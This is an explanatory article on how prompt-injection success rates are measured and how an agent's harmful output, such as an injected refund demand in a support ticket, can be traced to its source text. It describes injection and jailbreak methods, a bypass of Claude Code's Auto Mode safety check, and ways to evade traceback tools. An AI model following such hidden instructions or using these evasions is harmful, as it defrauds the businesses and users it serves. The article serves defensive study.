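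In browser-use tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70 percent of the time without safeguards. The Space Lab reports that none succeeded across 129 scenarios with the safeguards on. The safeguards check what the model reads for injections and use a separate classifier to review risky actions. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, though it publishes more detail than most companies.

OpenAI reported a different kind of figure in October 2026. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the model's robustness as 99.99 percent against direct injections and 97.13 percent against indirect ones, which implies that it failed about 2.9 percent of the indirect tests. Whether that is better or worse than Opus 5's result depends on how hard the attacks were and how many attempts each test included. A few months earlier, OpenAI had reported in *GPT-Red* (2026)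 that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they scored too well for the tests to separate them.

People who invent new attacks succeed more often than a fixed list of attacks does. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 indirect attacks on 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least sometimes. The organizers wanted to know whether an attacker could hijack an agent without the user noticing. Counting only concealed hijackings will give a lower rate than counting all of them, so comparisons between this competition's rates and those from other tests would need care.

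A test in August 2026 shows that a success rate of zero may apply only to the attacks that were tried. Anthropic had hired an outside firm to test Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded a success rate of 0.00 percent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a new attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time on a small sample. His attack gave the model no explicit instruction, so it may not count as a prompt injection in the narrow sense. The 720 runs are good evidence about those 72 scenarios, but repeating them could not reveal a weakness that none of them tested for.

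Help Net Security describes a similar gap for PIPETTE, a training method that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and then trains the agent against them. Standard attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10 percent of the 40 weak cases. The same tests included a detector, PromptGuard, which blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE in one comparison. But it threw out whole documents along with the injections, so the agent using it completed only 16 percent of its users' tasks.

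### When two rates measure different things

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates have no sound basis. For a fair comparison, they say, the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the tests must actually measure those quantities. They found published comparisons with much the same flaw as declaring a new medical treatment better because more of its patients were alive after two years than were alive after three years on the old one.

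One of their cases is a study that reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own attack and 31 percent for an older one. The researchers sampled 392 responses to each request for the new attack and counted a success if the best one qualified, but they sampled only one response for the older attack. If a single response has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98 percent, so the 89 percent could be due more to the number of tries than to the attack.

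The same study claimed that certain sampling settings made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two versions of Llama 2 with 100 harmful requests, sampling 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests for which at least one of the 49 responses succeeded rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and 49 tries made at least one success on those requests much more likely. A developer who counted the best of 49 responses would therefore report a less safe model even though the average success rate for single responses had barely changed.

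Someone or something also has to decide whether an attack succeeded. Researchers often give this job to another model or a simple program, called a judge. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge recognizes a share $t$ of real successes but also accepts a share $f$ of failures, the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems with the same true rate of 50 percent and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on both. The measured rates can still differ. They are 46 and 60 percent if $t$ and $f$ are 76 and 16 percent on the first system and 90 and 30 percent on the second.

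A judge's mistakes inflate the measured success rate more when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.2 percent and the judge counts 1 in 100 failed attempts as a success, the measured rate would be about 1.2 percent, six times the true rate. Over 15 attempts per case, these mistakes alone would mark 14 percent of cases as broken. Tests of agents may have less of this problem, because a judge can check whether a refund went through instead of grading a piece of writing.

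Nguyen and colleagues found much larger disagreements in October 2026. They tried eight jailbreaks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. Attacks that translated the request into a language with little training data succeeded 96.0 percent of the time when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7 percent when a model assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one of the target models, they read the 50 responses that a scoring model had picked out and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which a judge looking for refusals would count as a success.

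The researchers also changed the number of tries allowed for two attacks, one that repeatedly rewrites the request and one that wraps it in layers of fiction. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 responses and the fictional attack only one. It trailed by 50 points when each was limited to five. But the second comparison also allowed the rewriting attack fewer separate searches, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of responses alone.

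In a conversation, an attacker can also respond to a refusal and try again. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models with single messages and with whole conversations. GPT-5.4 failed 2.7 percent of the time on single messages and 24.7 percent in conversations. Amazon's Nova Micro did better in conversations, failing 30.9 percent of the time compared with 64.9 percent on single messages. A buyer could pick a different model depending on which of the two results he read. Cisco's tests appear closer to jailbreaking than to injection through outside material, as do the experiments by Nguyen and Chouldechova and their colleagues. Their percentages may not apply to injected emails and web pages, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts and mistaken judges does.

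### Successes that needed no attack

An attack success rate can also include outputs that would have occurred without the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and sent each one unaltered to a version of Llama 2, 50 times at a high temperature. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88 percent with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate, but the jailbreak may have added little compared with repeating the original request.

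Some of those requests were also harmless, such as questions about how adult websites charge their subscribers. Of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly did. The test still counts a model's answer to a harmless request as a successful attack.

Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result when they sent 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, their stricter judge rated no responses as successes. When they sent each one 100 times, it rated at least one response as a success for half of the requests, although some of the responses were incoherent or irrelevant.

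The corresponding check for an injection is to run the same ticket without the hidden sentence. In the kettle example, the agent still issues the forbidden refund on 9 percent of those runs. The chance of at least one refund in ten runs is 61 percent, so a test that allowed ten attempts would usually record a successful attack even if the hidden sentence had no effect.

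## What does it mean for an injection to cause an output?

An investigator can make three claims about the kettle refund. The first is that the injection was present, which he can check by reading the ticket's hidden text. The second is that it made a refund more likely, which he can check by running the ticket many times with and without it. The third is that this refund would not have happened without it. Only the third addresses what the shop wants to know, which is whether the injection caused this particular refund.

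A hidden sentence may make refunds much more common and still have played no part in a particular refund, since a few would have happened anyway. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) follow Judea Pearl in separating association (what tends to occur together), intervention (what happens when someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened on a past occasion if something had been different). They complain that researchers often blur these distinctions. Running the ticket again without the hidden sentence is an intervention, which produces new outcomes but doesn't show how the original run would have ended.

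Courts regularly ask counterfactual questions. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where a patient must show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the breach in care.

### Replaying the ticket

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software for running such experiments on agents. Its main example is also a support agent that reads an embedded demand for a refund. The software can edit the agent's context or replace a tool result, and the agent then redoes all its later decisions. Because those decisions are partly random, the software repeats the run many times and reports the share of bad outcomes. The demonstrations use mock tools, so replays don't move real money.

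Suppose the shop replays the kettle ticket 200 times as the customer sent it and 200 times without the hidden sentence. These counts replace the probabilities invented for the ticket earlier. The replays with the sentence produce 40 refunds, or 20 percent (95 percent interval about 15 to 26 percent), compared with 4 refunds, or 2 percent (about 0.8 to 5 percent), in the replays without it. The 2 percent is the base rate, the probability of the harmful output when the injection is absent. The intervals are far apart, so the shop has good evidence that the sentence raised the probability of a refund.

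The chance that the sentence caused any one of the 40 refunds may be 90 percent, but that estimate relies on an assumption we can't test with the replays. It comes from expecting about 4 of the refunds anyway and attributing the other 36 to the sentence.

### The probability of necessity

The quantity the shop wants is the probability of necessity. This is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without some event, given that both did occur. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write it as

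$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true},\ Y = \text{true})$$

Here $X$ is the presence of the hidden sentence, $Y$ is the refund, and $Y_{x'}$ is whether there would have been a refund if the sentence had been absent. No one can observe $Y$ and $Y_{x'}$ on the same occasion. But if $p_1$ is the refund rate with the sentence and $p_0$ the rate without it, the probability of necessity must lie in the range

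$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

as long as $p_1$ is at least as large as $p_0$. (If it is smaller, the lower limit is zero.)

If the agent handles this ticket on 1,000 occasions, and everything random about each run is held fixed, then each occasion has one definite outcome with the sentence and one without it. The limits arise because the replays show how many occasions end in a refund with the sentence and how many without it, but not how many end in a refund both ways. The table compares the measured rates with those for a much weaker injection, which raises the refund rate from 8 to 10 percent.

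| Per 1,000 occasions | Rates of 20% and 2% | Rates of 10% and 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds with the sentence | 200 | 100 |
| Refunds without it | 20 | 80 |
| Most that could happen both ways | 20 | 80 |
| Fewest that needed the sentence | 180 | 20 |
| Most that needed the sentence | 200 | 100 |
| Probability of necessity | 90 to 100% | 20 to 100% |

If the system issues a refund 20 percent of the time with the injected sentence and 2 percent of the time without it, the sentence was very probably necessary for a given refund. If the rates are 10 and 8 percent, the sentence could have been necessary for anywhere from one in five of the refunds to all of them.

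More replays reduce a different kind of uncertainty, the error in the measured rates. The lower limit of 90 percent is calculated as if those rates were exact. If the true rates were 15 and 5 percent, near the ends of their intervals, the lower limit would be 67 percent. Distinguishing a gap between 10 and 8 percent from chance takes far more replays, roughly 1,600 of each version. But even a million replays would leave the range at 20 to 100 percent, because they would only measure the two rates more precisely. Tian and Pearl prove that no one can narrow these limits without further assumptions.

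The upper limit matters only when refunds are common. If the agent refunded this ticket on 90 percent of runs with the sentence and 60 percent without it, then out of 1,000 occasions, 900 would end in a refund with the sentence, and only 400 would end without a refund if the sentence were absent. At most 400 of the 900 refunds could therefore have depended on the sentence, and the probability of necessity would be between 33 and 44 percent.

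An injection that usually fails can still be the likely cause of a particular output. Tian and Pearl also define the probability of sufficiency, which here is the probability that adding the sentence would have produced a refund in a run that had neither. If refunds occur in 20 percent of runs with the sentence and 2 percent without it, this probability is only 18 to 20 percent. So a vendor who shows that an attack fails four times in five has shown almost nothing about whether it caused the refund that occurred.

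According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held an exposure responsible for a disease if it more than doubles the risk. The lower limit on the probability that the exposure caused the disease is then above 50 percent, which meets the standard of "more probable than not". The hidden sentence easily passes this test because it multiplied the refund rate by ten. An injection that raised the rate from 8 to 10 percent would fail, but that wouldn't show that it probably wasn't the cause, because the probability could still be as high as 100 percent.

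### Whose base rate?

These limits also hold only if nothing else differs between the cases with the sentence and the cases without it. Replays of one ticket meet this condition because the investigator decides which runs include the sentence. The shop's ordinary records may not meet it, because attackers choose which tickets include the sentence and may prefer cases that an honest agent would refuse.

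Tian and Pearl give an example, with figures they admit are contrived, in which the family of a man who died after choosing to take a drug sues its maker. In a randomized trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests a 12.5 percent chance that the drug was responsible for his death. Outside the trial, half of all patients chose the drug. Only 2 in 1,000 of them died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoided it. The deaths among avoiders come to 14 in 1,000 of all patients, which equals the trial's death rate without the drug. So everyone who would have died without the drug was among those who avoided it. The patients who chose it would all have survived without it, and the probability that it killed the man is 100 percent.

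A shop that used the refund rate for tickets in general as its base rate could be wrong by a similar amount, in either direction. It needs the refund rate for this customer's ticket and order record.

### When subtraction is correct

The simple subtraction gives the lower limit. It is exactly right if the sentence never prevents a refund, because every refund that occurs without the sentence then also occurs with it, and the overlap is as large as it can be. This assumption is called monotonicity, or "no prevention" in epidemiology, where it means that exposure to a hazard never protects anyone.

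Monotonicity can fail, though it seems reasonable for a sentence that demands a refund. An agent trained to resist injections may detect the sentence and pass the ticket to a human on some runs where, given a clean ticket, it would have misread the date and paid. Suppose the sentence prevents 50 of the 80 refunds that occur without it in the weaker case. Then only 30 refunds occur both with and without the sentence, and 70 of the 100 that occur with it would not have occurred without it. The probability of necessity is 70 percent instead of 20, although the refund rates in the replays are still 10 and 8 percent.

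An investigator can sometimes refute monotonicity. If adding the sentence lowers the refund rate, the sentence must be preventing some refunds. But a rise doesn't confirm the assumption, because it shows only that the sentence produces more refunds than it prevents.

Knowing more about how the system works can help when more data can't. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that Tian and Pearl's limits assume nothing about causal structure beyond what the data require, and that knowledge of that structure can tighten them. In a language model, part of the structure is the software that turns probabilities into tokens. Anyone can read that software's code, so the code might seem to settle how the two groups of refunds overlap.

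### One random number, two answers

Suppose the agent's decision depends on one token, and the injected sentence raises the probability of "refund" from 8 to 10 percent. We can check what would have happened without the sentence by reusing the random number that the sampler drew in the original run to select a token from the list for the clean ticket.

If "refund" comes first in both lists, the agent issues a refund for any number below 0.10 with the sentence and below 0.08 without it. Since the agent issued a refund, the number must have been below 0.10. If it was below 0.08, the agent would have issued the refund even without the sentence. The sentence was necessary only if the number was between 0.08 and 0.10, which is a fifth of the range below 0.10, so the probability of necessity is 20 percent.

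If "refund" is moved to the end of the list for the clean ticket, that run issues a refund for numbers above 0.92, which is still 8 percent of them. The run with the injected sentence issues one for numbers below 0.10. No number is in both ranges, so none of the refunds issued with the sentence would have been issued without it, and the probability of necessity is 100 percent. The model, the ticket and the frequency of every output are the same as before.

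A rule that links the random draws of two runs in this way is called a coupling. If the clean run uses a random number independent of the original, the result is 92 percent, because 92 percent of clean runs end without a refund.

| How the two runs are linked | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|
| Same number, "refund" first in both lists | 20% |
| Separate numbers | 92% |
| Same number, "refund" first in one list and last in the other | 100% |

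Some real samplers sort their list of options by probability, so the order can change with the context. With more than two options, even if the order is the same in both runs, the second run's outcome can depend on which order is used. Oberst and Sontag consider four outcomes with probabilities of 25, 25, 30 and 20 percent, which a change in the situation turns into 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent. Suppose the second outcome occurred, so the number drawn was between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, the same number gives the third outcome. If the third and fourth outcomes were swapped in the list in both runs, it would give the fourth.

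Either way, a run that produced the second outcome always produces a different one after the change, though the second outcome's probability is 25 percent before and after. If that outcome were a refund and the change removed a hidden sentence, the sentence would count as necessary for every refund but have no effect on the refund rate. Oberst and Sontag point out that the two orders cannot be distinguished from data, since each outcome is equally frequent under both.

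### Gumbel-max sampling

They proposed a sampler that avoids such results. Instead of drawing one number for the whole list, Gumbel-max sampling draws a separate random number for each token, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \left( \frac{z_i}{T} + g_i \right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the token's score, $T$ is the temperature, and $u_i$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The two logarithms give $g_i$ a Gumbel distribution, so each token has the same probability of being chosen as in ordinary sampling, but the choice no longer depends on the order of the list.

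In the earlier three-token example, the scores for "refuse", "ask" and "refund" were 2, 1 and 0, and the hidden sentence raised the score for "refund" to 2. Suppose the temperature was 1 and the random numbers were 0.3, 0.1 and 1.2.

| Token | Random number | Total with the sentence | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| ask | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| refund | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

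The agent issues a refund with the sentence and refuses without it, so this refund needed the sentence. If the random number for "refund" had been 2.6, its total would have been 4.6 with the sentence and 2.6 without it, and the agent would have issued the refund both times. Across all possible random numbers, 79 percent of the refunds in this example needed the sentence.

If nobody saved the random numbers, an investigator can still narrow them down, because the chosen token must have had the highest total. Ravfogel and colleagues draw sets of numbers that fit an observed text, then use them to generate what a changed model would have written. They edited a small model, GPT2-XL, to place the Louvre in Rome. Although the edit was meant to change only the location, a sentence dating the museum's founding in Paris to 1308 became one dating it to 1108 in Rome, with a pope as the founder.

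Gumbel-max sampling has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a different token can replace the original only if its probability has risen relative to that of the original. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with tokens A and B, which have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. If the sampler picked A and a change in the prompt raises A to 70 percent, it must pick A again. Oberst and Sontag prove that, with only two options, stability implies monotonicity. So for a choice between paying and not paying, with rates of 10 and 8 percent, Gumbel-max sampling gives the lower limit of 20 percent.

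It is unclear whether that answer is right. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the choice of Gumbel noise mainly by precedent, since psychologists have modelled human choices in a similar way since the 1920s. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge an argument that stability suits only some applications, and they note that stability can fail when a sampler discards unlikely tokens, as many do. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that these token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that actually occurred. In the two-option case, the chance of a refund on the clean ticket rises from 8 to 80 percent once the investigator knows that the ticket with the sentence led to a refund. The method is therefore biased towards the conclusion that the refund would have happened anyway.

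### Maximal coupling

An investigator can also use a maximal coupling, which makes the two runs agree as often as possible. The runs then choose the same token with probability $1-d$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between their token distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's two probabilities.

Maximal coupling keeps the original token if its probability has not fallen. If its probability has fallen from $p$ to $q$, the coupling keeps it with probability $q/p$, and otherwise draws from the tokens whose probabilities have risen. In the three-token example, removing the sentence cuts the probability of "refund" from 42 to 9 percent. The clean run keeps "refund" about 21 percent of the time, so about 79 percent of refunds depended on the sentence. For a single choice of token, maximal coupling always gives the lower limit of the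 probability of necessity, however many options there are.

Mahale used synthetic probability distributions to compare maximal coupling with the simpler method of looking up one shared number. With 32 tokens and a total variation distance of 0.18, two runs agreed 82 percent of the time under maximal coupling and 41 percent with a shared number and a fixed list. When probability moves from one token to another, it shifts the boundary of every token listed between them, so the number can land on a different token even if that token's own probability hasn't changed. A longer list can make this much worse. At the same distance, agreement with a shared number fell from as much as 63 percent with 32 tokens to as little as 0.4 percent with 100,000, while maximal coupling stayed at 82 percent.

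If an investigator reuses the original random numbers and deletes a harmless sentence, the output may change because the boundaries moved, and he could easily conclude that the sentence was responsible. Maximal coupling reduces this risk, but it needs both sets of probabilities at every token, which according to Mahale takes one extra pass through the model per step.

Mahale did not test a language model, and he warns that all his figures except the 82 percent depend on how he built the distributions. Chatzi and colleagues tested real models on 2,000 questions from a public collection of chats, changing one token in each answer and regenerating the rest. With Llama 3, reusing the original random numbers kept the new text closer to the original than drawing fresh ones did, even with the simple lookup method, though Gumbel-max sampling kept it closer still. So reusing random numbers may be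 more useful in practice than the synthetic results suggest, perhaps because real models often put most of the probability on one or two tokens.

### Is there a fact about the single refund?

If an investigator had the sampler's code, its list of tokens and the original random numbers, he could in principle calculate what the shop's machine would have done with the clean ticket. In that sense, the single case has a definite answer. (He would still have to decide which random number goes with which token, since the two runs may differ in length.)

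But the answer could depend on the order in which the software lists tokens, which has nothing to do with refunds or the customer's actions. Two shops could run the same model on the same ticket, with identical refund rates, and reach opposite verdicts about the same customer because their software lists tokens differently. That difference seems a poor reason for the customer to owe the money back to one shop but not the other.

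Causal claims about a single case seem better grounded in medicine. Tian and Pearl explain that their probabilities represent ignorance about fixed conditions, such as a patient's genes. A patient who is sensitive to a drug today will probably be sensitive tomorrow, so it makes sense to ask how he would have done without it. They contrast this with quantum mechanics, where the randomness is intrinsic and there is no lasting condition to be ignorant of. A sampler falls somewhere between the two. The seed fixes its pseudo-random numbers, so they are as determinate as a patient's genes. But the next request uses different numbers, and we can't learn anything lasting about the agent or the ticket from the old ones.

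The question "would this refund have happened anyway?" probably has a precise answer only once someone has chosen a coupling, so an investigator who reports a single percentage should name the coupling he used. One argument for making maximal coupling the convention is that it changes the outcome as rarely as the probabilities allow. It also gives an accused customer the benefit of the doubt. A developer deciding whether to repair the agent may prefer to err toward treating the injected sentence as the cause.

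The choice of coupling makes little difference when the range is 90 to 100 percent. When the range is 20 to 100 percent, a confident verdict either way depends mostly on the coupling rather than the evidence.

### What replaces the injected text

The base rate also depends on what the ticket contains in place of the injection. Suppose the hidden text demands a refund and also mentions that the leak ruined a kitchen floor. The shop could delete all of it, replace it with neutral text of the same length, or remove only the demand. The refund rate with the original text is 20 percent, and the other rates in this table are invented.

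| Replacement | Refund rate | Lower limit of the probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 90% |
| Neutral text | 4% | 80% |
| Same facts, no instruction | 12% | 40% |

Deleting the hidden text measures its total effect. Replacing it with neutral text controls for the possibility that any extra paragraph distracts the agent from the purchase date. Removing only the instruction and keeping the facts isolates the effect of the instruction, which is what makes the text an injection. This distinction matters because customers are allowed to mention a ruined floor, and an agent that breaks the refund policy in response to that hardship has a different fault from one that follows instructions in a ticket.

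Replacing the hidden text with a version that states the same facts but omits the instruction is therefore usually the most relevant comparison for deciding whether an injection caused the refund. It is also the hardest to do well, because someone has to rewrite the text. If the new version still hints at what the agent should do, the injection will look less important than it was. Leaving out a persuasive fact will make it look more important. Keeping the visible complaint in every replay isolates the effect of the hidden text.

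Mahale doesn't delete steps when he studies an agent's run, because removing one puts the system in a situation it would never normally meet. He cites his own study of evidence about models' internal workings, in which pairs of reasonable analyses reached opposite conclusions 73 percent of the time. The analyses differed on seven choices, including what to put in place of a disabled part. The objection to deletion seems weaker for a hidden sentence, since a ticket without one is ordinary. It is stronger when the injected text fills a whole tool result, because deleting it leaves the agent with an empty reply from a tool that normally returns something.

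Even a trivial edit with no obvious bearing on the rest of a text can change what a model writes next. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 write a story about a captain and her trusty ship, then edited the opening sentence and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. Deleting the word "trusty" changed only the last few words, but changing "the endless sea" to "the endless blue" replaced a bitter ending with a reunion between the captain and her lost love.

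A single replay that ends differently after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the meaning of the deleted words mattered. Methods that score each passage of a context by leaving it out face the same sensitivity. The shop can measure this sensitivity by replaying the ticket many times with each of several neutral replacements for the hidden sentence. If ten harmless sentences produce refund rates from 1 to 9 percent, a rate of 10 percent with the hidden sentence could be due to the ticket's wording as much as to the demand for a refund.

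## Can the responsible text be found in the context?

In the experiments described so far, the investigator already knew which sentence to remove. A shop that discovers a forbidden refund may not know which text caused it. The agent's context could hold the ticket, months of correspondence, several help pages and the order record, and an injection could be in any of them. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, call this search context traceback. The task is to find the passages in a long context that contributed most to a given output.

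### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. The investigator cuts the context into passages and scores each one by how much its removal lowers the probability of the recorded output:

$$s_i = \log P(y \mid C) - \log P(y \mid C \text{ without } c_i)$$

Here $y$ is the output, $C$ is the full context and $c_i$ is the passage. The investigator gives the model the context followed by the recorded output, then multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token of that output. If the refund call has a probability of 0.20 with the full context and 0.02 without the hidden sentence, the sentence scores $\log(0.20/0.02)$, or 2.3. Leave-one-out avoids the sampling error of replays because it uses these probabilities directly and doesn't require the model to generate anything.

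But the score depends on the probability of one exact text. Suppose the recorded output includes a message that greets the customer by name, and the investigator removes the passage containing the name. That exact message might become ten times less likely while the chance of a refund stays the same, and the passage would still score 2.3. Scoring only the tokens of the refund call is therefore safer.

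Leave-one-out fails when two passages contain the same instruction. Suppose the attacker put the demand for a refund in both the ticket and an attached note. Removing either copy leaves the other, so the probability falls only from 0.20 to 0.18. Each copy then scores about 0.1, and an investigator could conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both would lower the probability to 0.02.

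An attacker doesn't need to plant two copies for this to happen. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about when a television series returns. One passage instructs the model to answer with a certain date, and another simply reports that date. Each passage can produce the answer without the other, so each conceals the other's effect. (They subtract the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms, but the problem is the same.)

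Scoring each passage alone, with the rest of the context removed, solves the problem of duplicates but fails when the output depends on a combination of passages. If one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither passage alone makes "Alice is taller than Charlie" a likely answer.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with both problems. The investigator starts with no passages and adds them one at a time in some order, recording how much each raises the log probability of the output. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

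In the example with two copies, the probability is 0.02 with neither copy, 0.18 with one and 0.20 with both. Whichever copy is added first raises the log probability by 2.2, and the other adds 0.1. Averaged over the two orders, each copy gets about 1.15, half of the total 2.3. This equal division is a convention, and it doesn't show what deleting a copy would have done. Deleting either one alone would have lowered the probability only from 0.20 to 0.18.

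The computation needed grows quickly with the length of the context. A story of 18,400 words divides into 184 passages of 100 words each, and there are about $10^{55}$ ways to choose which passages to include. In practice, researchers sample a few random orders of the passages. Wang and colleagues found that 20 orders still took about 71 minutes per output on a collection of stories of about that length. Five orders took 17 minutes but were much less accurate.

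### Searching in groups

TracLLM saves much of this work by scoring groups of passages. Suppose an investigator wants the five most influential passages in the 184-passage story. TracLLM keeps halving the story until it has more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 23. It estimates a Shapley value for each group and keeps the five with the highest values. It then halves those five and scores the resulting ten. After six rounds of scoring, it is left with five single passages. The search works because a group tends to score highly if it contains even one influential passage.

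Two refinements make TracLLM more accurate. A passage may contribute a lot only when another is already present, so averaging over all the orders in which passages can be added dilutes its score. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20 percent of the contributions it measures. It also repeats the search twice, once with leave-one-out and once with each group scored alone, and gives each passage its highest score from the three searches.

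Wang and colleagues prove that a search with Shapley values will find all the responsible passages if the output occurs either exactly when all of them are present or exactly when at least one is. The search must also return at least as many passages as there are to find. The support agent meets neither condition on the output, because it sometimes refused a refund when the hidden sentence was present and sometimes issued one when it was absent.

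### Reading attention weights

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later method from the same group, avoids most of these repeated calculations by using attention weights. When a model processes a token, it combines information from the tokens before it, and the attention weights are numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes. A model computes many sets of these weights across its layers.

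The investigator again gives the model the context followed by the recorded output, then averages the weights that link each token in the context to the tokens of the output. Scoring a passage by averaging over all its tokens has two weaknesses.

Attention to a passage tends to fall on a few tokens, often punctuation such as full stops, so averaging in the others adds mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore uses only the five tokens in each passage with the highest weights. Attention weights also sum to one, so several passages with the same instruction divide the attention between them, and each looks less important than it would alone.

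AttnTrace handles duplicates by scoring random samples of the context. It draws 30 samples, each containing 40 percent of the passages, and averages each passage's scores over them. If an attacker has planted an instruction five times, a sample that includes one copy includes on average only 1.6 of the other four, so each copy has less competition. The sampling also makes the ranking slightly random, because in the published formula a passage scores zero in every sample that leaves it out. A passage that happens to be in 15 samples therefore scores higher than an equally influential one in 12.

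### Accuracy and speed

To test TracLLM, its developers took 100 documents from each of three collections of Wikipedia passages, stories and meeting transcripts. Average document length ranges from about 10,600 to 18,400 words across the collections. They used a model to generate a wrong answer to a question about each document, then planted in five random places in the document an instruction to give that answer. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Each method had to return five passages. Wang and colleagues later tested AttnTrace on the same material.

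The table shows results for the Wikipedia documents. Precision is the share of returned passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of passages with planted text that the method returned.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 13% | 192 |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 77% | 4 |
| Shapley values, five orders | 68% | 55% | 456 |
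| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 |
| Plain average of attention | 77% | 63% | 2 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 |

Some planted instructions ran across two passages, so there were about six passages to find on average. Recall couldn't reach 100 percent because each method could return only five.

Scoring each passage separately took about a hundredth of the time TracLLM did and worked as well, because each planted instruction could produce the wrong answer by itself. TracLLM did better in harder cases. With a single planted instruction, its recall was 93 percent, compared with 84 percent for scoring passages separately. When two planted texts worked only in combination, its recall was 95 percent, compared with 14 percent. An attacker who knows that investigators score passages separately could split his instruction in two.

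AttnTrace improves on TracLLM mainly in speed. On the injection tests with a second model, Qwen-2-7B, the two were almost equally accurate. AttnTrace did better when the attacker planted false facts in a database instead of instructions. On one set of questions, its precision and recall were both 95 percent, compared with 80 percent for TracLLM, and it took 8 seconds instead of 135.

The developers also tried to evade AttnTrace by optimizing the wording of a planted text to produce the wrong answer while receiving little attention from the model. The attack still worked on most questions, but AttnTrace ranked the planted text first every time it succeeded. The test covered 50 questions, each with one planted text and ten clean documents, so AttnTrace had much less text to search than in the main experiments. An attack that scattered an instruction across four pieces was harder to trace. On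 the Wikipedia documents, AttnTrace returned 87 percent of the malicious passages, and 22 percent of the passages it returned were innocent.

### Why a planted answer is easier to find

In all these tests, the researchers planted the malicious text, so they knew it was there and which text it was. Someone investigating a real refund doesn't know whether the context contains an injection or where it would be. Both methods return as many passages as the investigator requests, even if the context contains no injection. With one planted instruction and five passages to return, TracLLM's precision was 24 percent, so about three in four of the passages it returned were not malicious. The developers could tell which ones because they knew what had been planted.

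The planted instructions also contained the wrong answer word for word. Wang and colleagues found that software that only compared the meaning of each passage with the output, without using the target model, reached 72 percent precision and 61 percent recall on the Wikipedia documents. Much of the task is therefore matching passages to the output. A refund call contains less to match because it is mostly a function name and an order number, and the visible complaint and order record may resemble it as closely as the hidden sentence does. The developers did test ten wrong answers that differed from the right ones by a single word. TracLLM reached 100 percent precision and 69 percent recall on these, which is encouraging, but ten cases are too few to be conclusive.

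The answer key may be wrong in some cases. In one test with planted false facts, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 68 percent of questions under attack and to 17 percent with no attack. So in up to a quarter of the "successful" attacks, the system might have given the same answer without the planted passages, but the test still counts those passages as responsible in every case.

The methods can't distinguish those cases because they use only a context and an output. Of the 40 refunds in the invented replays with the hidden sentence, perhaps four would have happened without it. If the agent made the same refund call after the same context each time, the sentence would get the same score in all 40 cases, apart from small random variation. A high score shows that the sentence supports the refund, but the probability of necessity also depends on the base rate, which a ranking of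 passages doesn't include. Leave-one-out does calculate a probability without the passage, but only for the exact output on record.

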